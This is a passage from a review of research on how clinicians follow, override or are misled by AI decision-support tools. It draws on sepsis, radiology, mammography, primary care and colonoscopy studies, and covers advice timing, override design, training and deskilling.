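Each physician treated four to six of these patients, choosing from 14 to 16 treatments each time, and saw the AI's advice in all but one case. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis specialists had already rated every treatment without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if they had given it their highest rating for that patient.

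| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No form of advice differed significantly from having no AI, although the single recommendation came close. Sivaraman and colleagues emphasise that physicians far outperformed the advice (56.3% optimal choices against 31.8%). The comparison with unaided physicians is more informative, because a physician who ignored the AI would also have outperformed it.

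The single recommendation produced some over-reliance. Physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good. The quality of the advice did affect how often they chose a neighbouring treatment, one that differed from the recommendation by a single step in either the fluid or the vasopressor. These choices fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was.

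Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation", and it resembles the negotiation that clinicians practised with the AI Clinician. When the recommendation was poor, neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones. This is encouraging, but it depends on the six cases used. If a good treatment had been further from the bad recommendation, moving partway towards the AI's advice could have led physicians away from a better plan.

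Giving physicians more freedom did not limit over-reliance. Lists of options to consider or avoid steered their decisions even though they could choose any treatment. Physicians shown options to consider chose a listed treatment in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians, and were no better at telling good lists from poor ones. When the list of options to avoid wrongly included good treatments, physicians became less likely to choose the listed treatments (4.1% instead of 15.5%).

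The researchers suspect that a single recommendation is quicker to understand and so leaves more attention for the patient. Their evidence is thin. Of the seven physicians who wrote that the AI had made them think harder about a case, five had seen the single recommendation. Physicians had clearer views on being shown options to avoid, and 23 said they would rather see what to do.

### How physicians use the information

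When a physician's decision matches the AI's advice, the advice may not have influenced it. In their study of reasoning cues, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 25 physicians training in critical care to think aloud while using different kinds of AI information to treat sepsis patients. They distinguished confirmation, where the physician already has a plan and the AI agrees with it, from acceptance, where the physician has no plan yet and adopts the AI's. Confirmation leaves the decision unchanged but makes the physician more confident, so it can give false reassurance, which the reliance ratios don't measure.

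All six physicians who saw a recommendation to take one patient off a second vasopressor agreed with it. But most physicians who saw other information, or none, judged the patient the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that the AI influenced them. Physicians rarely accepted a plan that conflicted with their first assessment, and did so only after finding a new reason for it. That reason could be a real insight or a rationalisation, and the study did not score decisions as right or wrong.

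Merely mentioning a treatment also made physicians more likely to consider it. Of the 19 physicians who saw any mention of diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for the same patient, 12 considered them and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six who saw no AI information considered them.

Some physicians second-guessed themselves when they saw what other clinicians had chosen. One was leaning towards stopping fluids and giving diuretics, but looked for another plan after seeing that "pretty much nobody did that". Others dismissed the majority's choice because they thought their colleagues intervene too readily. A treatment's popularity is weak evidence for it, since many of those colleagues faced the same uncertainty.

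The best example of an explanation prompting a useful check was a list of the patient's unusual features. The list included a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids, although a recent heart scan had found no current disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the list looked for more evidence and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid. A list of features that the patient shared with similar cases did not visibly influence anyone.

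Physicians can also catch dangerous advice without studying the explanation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a bedside chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for six sepsis patients, before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with extremely high or low doses.

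Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, but also 29% of the safe ones. The 92% in the paper's summary also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. These physicians were good at telling safe advice from unsafe, but the errors in the unsafe advice were extreme. Physicians can also reject a dose and still be partly swayed by it. The weight of advice, meaning how far physicians moved their own doses towards the AI's, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

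The screen showed four explanations at once: how the recommended dose compared with alternatives, its predicted effect on the risk of death, the five most influential factors, and the three most influential past cases. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the additional looks were at the recommendation itself. There was no clear increase for any explanation, although the sample was too small to rule one out. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each type did not match how much they looked at it.

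### When an explanation improves discrimination

Citations are a clear example of persuasion without better discrimination. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a 2026 study of 46 physicians, language model assistance raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) also compares answers that carried a supporting citation with answers that did not:

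| | Switched to the AI's right answer | Switched to the AI's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supporting citation | 34% | 8% | 26 points |
| Supporting citation | 77% | 65% | 12 points |

Physicians accepted far more correct answers from the AI when those answers included a citation, but they also gave up their own correct answers much more often. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways, such as covering better-studied questions.

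An explanation that improves decisions overall may not help people recognise the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but their effect on how often people followed the AI did not measurably depend on whether its advice was right.

The evidence most favourable to explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with or without GPT-4's help. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A single diagnosis with little or no explanation improved accuracy by 5.0 points, and a list of five possible diagnoses improved it by 2.5 points, but neither difference was statistically significant.

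Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning distinguished right from wrong advice better than those who saw a single diagnosis. They gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 more often when it was right (91–94% of cases against 81–90%) and about as often when it was wrong (30% against 25–31%). Radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses did worst, giving the top diagnosis in 63–80% of cases where it was wrong. As in the sepsis experiment, offering several options did not protect people from bad advice.

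The reasoning itself may not explain the benefit, because GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% when it gave a single diagnosis). When the researchers kept only cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant benefit. Radiologists were also just as likely to match a correct diagnosis when the reasoning behind it was flawed, which suggests they were not checking each step.

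An explanation can improve discrimination only if it looks different when the advice is wrong and the clinician can recognise the difference. GPT-4V's paragraphs about skin images did not look different, because they were just as fluent when the diagnosis was wrong. The heatmaps in the *JAMA* trial did look different, but clinicians did not recognise a mark over bone as a warning. The note about heart valve disease met both conditions, because physicians could compare it with a recent scan. A citation can also meet both, but only if the physician opens the source and checks that it supports the answer.

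## Timing, reading order and the effort of overriding

A clinician can check an explanation or open a citation only if the advice reaches her before she acts. Her response to the advice also depends on when it arrives, whether she has already formed a view, and how much work it takes to disagree.

### When advice arrives and who receives it

The Kenyan clinic network Penda Health found that useful advice can come too late. In the first version of its language-model tool, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, which they did in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version, AI Consult, which checks the record automatically. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps to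 the patient and felt uncomfortable changing them. The tool now runs whenever the clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on.

Penda chose a fast model over slower ones that reason at length because late feedback was hard to act on. It also added a green tick for cases with no concerns, because clinicians had been waiting in case a warning appeared. Some clinicians still wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so the advice came too late.

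Advice can also come too early. In the interview studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, clinicians reported rejecting predictions about patients who did not yet look ill, particularly when treatment could do harm. A nurse whose job was to pass sepsis alerts to emergency doctors at one hospital said the doctors would not treat patients whose vital signs were stable, although the alert was meant to prompt treatment before those signs changed. TREWS, the sepsis system from Johns Hopkins, avoids some of this resistance by waiting for a sign of organ dysfunction, which makes its alerts easier to believe but leaves less time to act on them.

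### AI before, during or after the clinician's own reading

| When the AI's answer appears | How it works on the clinician | Main risk | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she reads | Anchoring: she starts from the AI's answer and adjusts it. | She adjusts too little when the AI is wrong. | Can be low, because she starts with a draft. |
| While she reads | Concurrent checking: she compares the advice with the evidence as she works. | She looks only for something that confirms her plan. | Reading the advice interrupts her work. |
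| After she has answered | Second look: she reconsiders the cases where she and the AI disagree. | She defends an answer that was wrong. | A full reading, plus time for each disagreement. |

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) compared veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's answer from the start with those who recorded a provisional answer first. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first therefore makes radiologists more likely to keep both correct and incorrect answers, so whether it helps depends on whether the radiologist or the AI is more accurate.

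A trial with a highly accurate AI fits this account. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US doctors written cases to diagnose. One group saw a language model's analysis first. The other answered using ordinary references, then saw the analysis and could revise. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they saw its analysis second and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI alone scored 87%, so anchoring on its answer usually moved doctors closer to the correct one. With a weaker model, doctors who saw the analysis first could score lower than those who saw it second.

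Doctors were also slightly quicker when they saw the AI first, taking 631 seconds per case rather than 688, but this difference was not significant either. The difference was significant, at 92 seconds, only in an unplanned analysis that left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

The trial also showed that a doctor's own answer can influence a language model's second opinion. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The model had instructions to disregard these answers, but its suggestions still moved closer to them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the model did. A doctor could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation when it partly reflects her own opinion, much as the Danish doctors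 counted a redundant dipstick result as new evidence. A system could avoid this problem by finishing its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer, and showing her the analysis only after she has committed to that answer.

Reading a scan before seeing the AI's output does not reliably protect against plausible AI errors. In the radiology experiment with altered AI outputs, radiologists who had already reached the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one in about a third of cases. But an experiment with mock jurors suggests that reading the scan both before and after seeing the AI's output may protect a radiologist in a malpractice case.

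There is less evidence on AI that gives advice while the clinician works. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with live AI assistance and 65% without. No group saw the same advice before or after the consultation, so the benefit may not depend on when the advice was given.

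Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases with various AI tools. When the clinicians used a chatbot freely, they tended to skim its answer for one detail that confirmed their thinking and then move on, so having advice during a case did not ensure that they checked it. They examined the output more critically when the software laid out its reasoning visually, or when they had to write a formal note to the model as if consulting a specialist.

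In breast screening, two radiologists often read each mammogram, and software can take the place of one. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The odds that they corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the AI had made it. Telling them whether the AI or a radiologist had made the marks raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%.

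Despite this extra scrutiny, the final decision was right less often when the AI read first (80.8% of readings) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers removed about half of the false alarms (193 of 394) and dismissed 4% of the correct findings (13 of 316).

### The PRAIM safety net

In PRAIM, a study of AI in Germany's breast screening programme, radiologists could receive the software's advice before or after their own reading (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software labelled clearly unsuspicious examinations "normal" before the radiologist opened them. For examinations it rated highly suspicious, it showed no alert at first. If the radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious,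 a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to accept or reject the suggestion.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI software | 260,739 |
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Safety-net alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Breast cancer diagnosed | 204 |

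The alert appeared only after a radiologist disagreed with the AI, so the 48% acceptance rate measures how often radiologists changed their decision. They overrode the other 1,156 alerts. Finding out how often they were right to do so will take two to three years of follow-up, to see which of these women develop cancer.

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a high yield for images that a radiologist had just judged unsuspicious. A second radiologist also read every mammogram and may have caught some of these 204 cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far in writing that they would otherwise have been missed. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that does not always progress, so some of these women may have had treatment they did not need.

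Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations labelled "normal" to a consensus conference, and 20 of the women in this group had cancer. Not all of these referrals were overrides, because some radiologists used software that did not display the label.

The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations labelled "normal", 30 seconds for unlabelled ones and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. These figures overstate the effect of the advice, since suspicious images take longer to read anyway.

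Overall, after statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled similar proportions. The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose which software to use for each examination. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest because it had better zoom tools and made it easier to share marks with colleagues. But that program could not show the safety-net alerts. When both of a woman's radiologists used the usual program, neither saw an alert, even though the AI rated 3,140 of these examinations highly suspicious. A count of overrides would not include these cases.

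Other screening programmes use AI to change how many people read each image. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) added AI after two human readings to send further cases for review. This found more cancers but could only add work. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI's output determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds with this approach and 1.76 with standard double reading, so the lighter workload did not appear to lead to more missed cancers.

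The largest time savings come from removing human readings. A simulation in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) found that replacing the second reader with AI would cut reading time by 32%. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, the company behind the PRAIM software now has EU certification for the AI to report clearly normal examinations without a radiologist reading them, so nobody can override the AI on those examinations.

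### What it takes to disagree

| Design | What the clinician must do to override | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Passive display | Nothing | She misses correct advice. |
| Dismissible alert | Click once | She dismisses correct advice out of habit. |
| Compulsory reason | Select or type a reason | She enters anything that lets her continue. |
| Hard stop | Change the order or get someone's permission | Wrong advice delays treatment. |
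| Preselected order | Notice the order and remove it | Wrong advice goes through unnoticed. |

Overriding a recommendation usually takes less work than accepting it, but the reverse is true when the system preselects the order. Clinicians who are required to give a reason for an override have to stop, but they can still enter one without thinking, as the strings of random letters in the Saudi records showed. In general, making overrides harder will raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice unless the added effort goes into checking the advice.

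A near-total hard stop can delay urgent treatment. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, tested one in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert was meant to stop doctors from combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that can make warfarin cause bleeding. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 57% of alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. By the usual measure the alert worked very well, but the researchers ended the trial early because it had delayed urgent treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

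That alert followed a fixed rule about a known interaction. A hard stop based on a prediction would block many more clinicians who were right. For instance, most alerts from the updated Epic sepsis model were false. A hard stop makes most sense where the advice is nearly always correct, a short delay does little harm, and someone can lift the block quickly in an emergency.

### How Penda Health handled severe warnings

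Penda's tool falls between a dismissible alert and a hard stop. A yellow warning appears as a bell that the clinician can ignore. A red warning, used for serious problems, opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. She can then leave her decision unchanged.

Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. The software also checked the other clinicians' records without showing them the results, so Korom and colleagues could compare the share of visits in each group that ended with a red warning unresolved. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the warnings were having very little effect.

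Penda then gave its staff more active support. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached others, training sessions covered real cases in which a red warning had improved care, and clinicians were shown how often they left warnings unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The rate of unresolved warnings fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it in the first month, but the difference was not significant. During the period of active support, they made 13% fewer.

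Coaching probably helped, but Penda had also sped up the tool and fixed faults in how it displayed warnings. These faults may have contributed to the death of an infant with low oxygen during the first month. The model had produced several red warnings, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Despite the coaching, the clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved improved at first and then slipped back.

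The rate of unresolved warnings is a risky target. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red treatment warning. In the other visits, nearly a third, they found no significant error, and the clinician may have been right to override. One clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. A clinician ranked on clearing warnings may change a sound prescription or reword her notes until the warning disappears. Independently rated errors also fell, which suggests that clinicians did more than make warnings disappear, although the reviewers, like the AI, had only the notes to judge from.

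The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Afterwards, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they did not feel better, but the study was too small to detect a difference of that size. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and helped to write it.

### Time pressure, colleagues and superiors

Interviews explain more fully why clinicians follow or work around a system, but they record reported reasons, not measured effects. Yang, Cheng and Kuo (2025), in *Qualitative study on physicians’ acceptance of a clinical decision support system*, interviewed 17 kidney specialists at a Taiwanese hospital. Their system uses fixed rules, not machine learning, to recommend drug doses for anaemia in patients on haemodialysis, a treatment that filters the blood. All 17 called it helpful but estimated that they followed only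 50% to 90% of its recommendations. In an earlier analysis, prescriptions matched the system's advice 78.6% of the time.

Some of these doctors admitted that, when busy, they adopted a reasonable-looking dose without rechecking the patient's data. Some also thought they might fail to adjust a drug if the system made no recommendation (an omission error). In the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, however, clinicians said they had too little time to fully use the AI's features. The two accounts are compatible if hurried clinicians do whatever takes least effort. They would accept a ready-made dose because it saves a calculation, but may skip a risk score because it gives them more to read.

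The same reasoning explains many workarounds. One Taiwanese doctor complained of systems that constantly interrupt, and said "if you don't follow their instructions, you get stuck". Clinicians in the review by Parsons and colleagues reported that entering data for the AI did not fit the way they cared for patients. A clinician who writes her notes after the visit, or a radiologist who switches to a more convenient program, may avoid the advice without objecting to it. Some clinicians also objected to coercion on principle. Twelve of the 17 kidney specialists said the system must never issue prescriptions on its own, however strong the evidence for it.

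The specialists also said that peer recognition and directives from superiors influenced whether they accepted the advice, and 14 reported that their supervisors supported the system. A senior colleague conducted the interviews, so the specialists may have overstated their enthusiasm. In several studies reviewed by Parsons and colleagues, clinicians also valued endorsement from colleagues. Trusting a colleague who has compared the system's advice with patients' outcomes is sensible. But a manager's instruction is not evidence that the advice is accurate, and it may lead clinicians to follow the advice even when they have good reason to doubt it.

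Disagreement with an AI can be useful even when the clinician keeps her original plan. Clinicians told researchers that these disagreements had prompted them to consult a colleague, examine the patient again, order a test or watch the patient more closely. They can do this only if they have time and the system lets them pause without blocking urgent treatment.

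## Training and experience with the tool

At Penda Health, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell by about half after colleagues coached clinicians on real cases and showed them their own records, though improvements to the tool probably contributed. Training is attractive because a hospital can offer it without changing the software. However, clinicians learn widely different things, and each would affect overrides differently.

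| Kind of learning | Example | How it could change overrides |
|---|---|---|
| General AI education | Language models can state errors fluently. | She checks more advice, but does not know which advice to doubt. |
| Instruction on one product's known failures | This bleed detector often flags calcium. | She rejects more false flags of that kind, but may relax about other errors. |
| Practice with feedback | She learns which of her practice decisions were wrong. | She adjusts to the tool's strengths and weaknesses, if the practice cases resemble her patients. |
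| Experience in use | The tool has usually been right on her ward. | She decides faster, from habits that may or may not be sound. |

General education can make clinicians warier of all advice, so they reject more right recommendations as well as more wrong ones. Instruction on a particular product can help them be more selective because it links an error to something they can see. The Danish doctors, for example, had a rule of thumb for a negative dipstick but none for a negative result from the AI tool, and they gave the AI result too little weight. A short lesson might have supplied one, though the experiment did not test this. Product-specific lessons also go out of date. What a nurse learned about false alarms from version 1 of Epic's sepsis model may not apply to version 2.

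### Trained physicians and deliberate errors

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether physicians with AI training still follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who took part between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The entry criteria required only ten hours of instruction, including hands-on practice, according to FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*.

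Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) and ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three cases. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

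| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

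Automation bias may not account for the whole gap. The control group received sound advice on six cases and the other group on only three, so a physician who ignored every wrong recommendation would still have had less help than the control group. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from physicians being misled.

The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but not whether training made them less vulnerable. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, can't answer the question either, because all 60 of its physicians had also been trained.

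Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a warning at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which this time contained errors in three cases for every physician. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they saw a percentage rating and a traffic light based on the average assessment of three other language models. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

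This trial tested a nudge rather than training, but it suggests what the 20-hour course may have lacked. A physician who knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes still has to work out which answer is wrong, and the traffic light flagged it. The trial can't separate the light's effect from the benchmark figure's. The cues may also work less well in practice, because other models can probably catch an error planted by researchers more easily than one that all the models tend to make.

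### Practising on wrong advice

Some researchers want training to expose clinicians to AI errors before they occur in patient care. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations that include intentionally wrong AI advice. It also recommends that clinicians make a habit of assessing the patient first and pausing when the AI contradicts the bedside findings. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the limits of AI and then practiced diagnosis with a chatbot.

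The case for such practice is that a run of good advice can leave people unprepared for bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so it is unclear how much these contributed to the later errors.

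Seeing too many errors can also make clinicians trust a tool too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, cites studies in which clinicians' trust dropped sharply after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. This risk is greatest when practice cases contain far more errors than the tool makes in real use.

Suppose a course raises the share of wrong advice that clinicians reject from 40% to 70%, and the share of right advice they reject from 10% to 20%. In a practice set where half of the advice is wrong, clinicians would make 150 more correct rejections and 50 more mistaken ones per 1,000 recommendations, so the course would look successful. With a real tool that is right 95% of the time, they would make only 15 more correct rejections and 95 more mistaken ones. The course might still be worthwhile if following wrong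 advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice, but a test with planted errors would not show whether it does.

Feedback must include the right answer to be useful. Physicians treating a made-up disease saw each patient's outcome but did not learn from it that the AI's labels were worthless. An instructor who uses past scans with confirmed diagnoses can show clinicians directly which advice was wrong. No randomised trial seems to have compared clinicians with and without such training and counted right and wrong overrides separately. Penda's results come closest, but it coached only clinicians who had the tool.

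### Use over months and years

Clinicians learn most of what they know about a tool by using it. In *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025) examined 67 papers on decision support systems in hospitals, from the first weeks after launch to 18 years later. They grouped the factors that helped or hindered use by how long the hospital had had the system, but did not count how many studies found that use rose, fell or stayed the same.

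The underlying studies offered little basis for such a count. Only five papers reported results for more than one period, and Newton and colleagues say that none was designed to study change over time. Another 196 papers would have qualified for the review but did not report how long the system had been running.

In the first six months of use, clinicians often lacked the skill to use the system, could not see how it worked and lost time using it. Between seven and twelve months, they reported more skill, but also began to doubt the data behind the recommendations and to notice delays and new kinds of error. In studies of the second to fifth years of use, they commonly combined the advice with their own judgement and rejected it when the two conflicted. In one of these studies, on chemotherapy prescribing, clinicians had become more "watchful" of what the system did automatically. Workarounds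 mostly appeared later.

Newton and colleagues take this as support for the theory that familiarity helps clinicians see a system's limits. It may be, but the review did not assess whether clinicians were right to reject advice that conflicted with their own judgement. The evidence for the second to fifth years comes from six papers, all on systems that follow explicit rules or guidelines. A doctor can learn where a dosing rule fails more easily than where a neural network does. The early and late studies also cover different systems, and hospitals may have dropped the ones that clinicians found least useful.

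New staff may miss out on both training and experience. Newton and colleagues found only one paper that considered staff turnover and none on how newcomers learn a system already in place. The later studies rarely mentioned training or other support. A junior doctor who arrives in a system's fourth year of use may therefore pick up her colleagues' habit of dismissing an alert without knowing why they started.

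### Deskilling and the ability to override

Relying on a tool for a long time may also weaken the skill a clinician needs to override it, a problem called deskilling. A radiologist who no longer practises searching for small bleeds unaided may fail to recognise a false flag or to find a bleed the software missed.

Deskilling differs from automation bias, which can affect someone whose skills are intact. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On examinations where the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI. If they had lost the skill, they would have done badly without the AI as well.

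The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI software marks possible polyps on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. For colonoscopies done without AI, the researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in the three months before the introduction with the rate in the three months after. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer.

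The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. The outcome was the percentage of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

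| | Before AI | AI period, with AI | AI period, without AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group's performance changed significantly after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days. The Norwegian study could have missed some loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors, because they had over a year of additional practice by the final phase and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in it. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. An accompanying editorial,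 *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this result reassuring, but ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a decline in that study too.

Deskilling may not explain the fall in adenoma detection at the Polish centres. Even examinations with AI found adenomas less often than unaided examinations had before AI was introduced, although that difference was not statistically significant. The AI may have only partly made up for lost skill, or something else may have lowered detection throughout the second period. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says the heavier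 workload could explain the result. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. A doctor who hurries finds fewer adenomas without losing any skill. The fall in detection was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to drop back by chance.

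In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who work with reliable AI shift their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails or misleads, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Another letter recommends the same for trainees, who might otherwise never learn to search without AI. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses and that trials must establish whether the effect is real.

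None of these colonoscopy studies measured overrides, such as how often doctors dismissed a false mark, so it is still an inference that losing skill makes doctors worse at overriding the AI. A falling override rate may mean that clinicians have learned to trust good advice, or that they are accepting bad advice because they can no longer see what is wrong with it. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, which would help distinguish the two. Steady performance without the AI would suggest the first explanation, and a decline would suggest the second.

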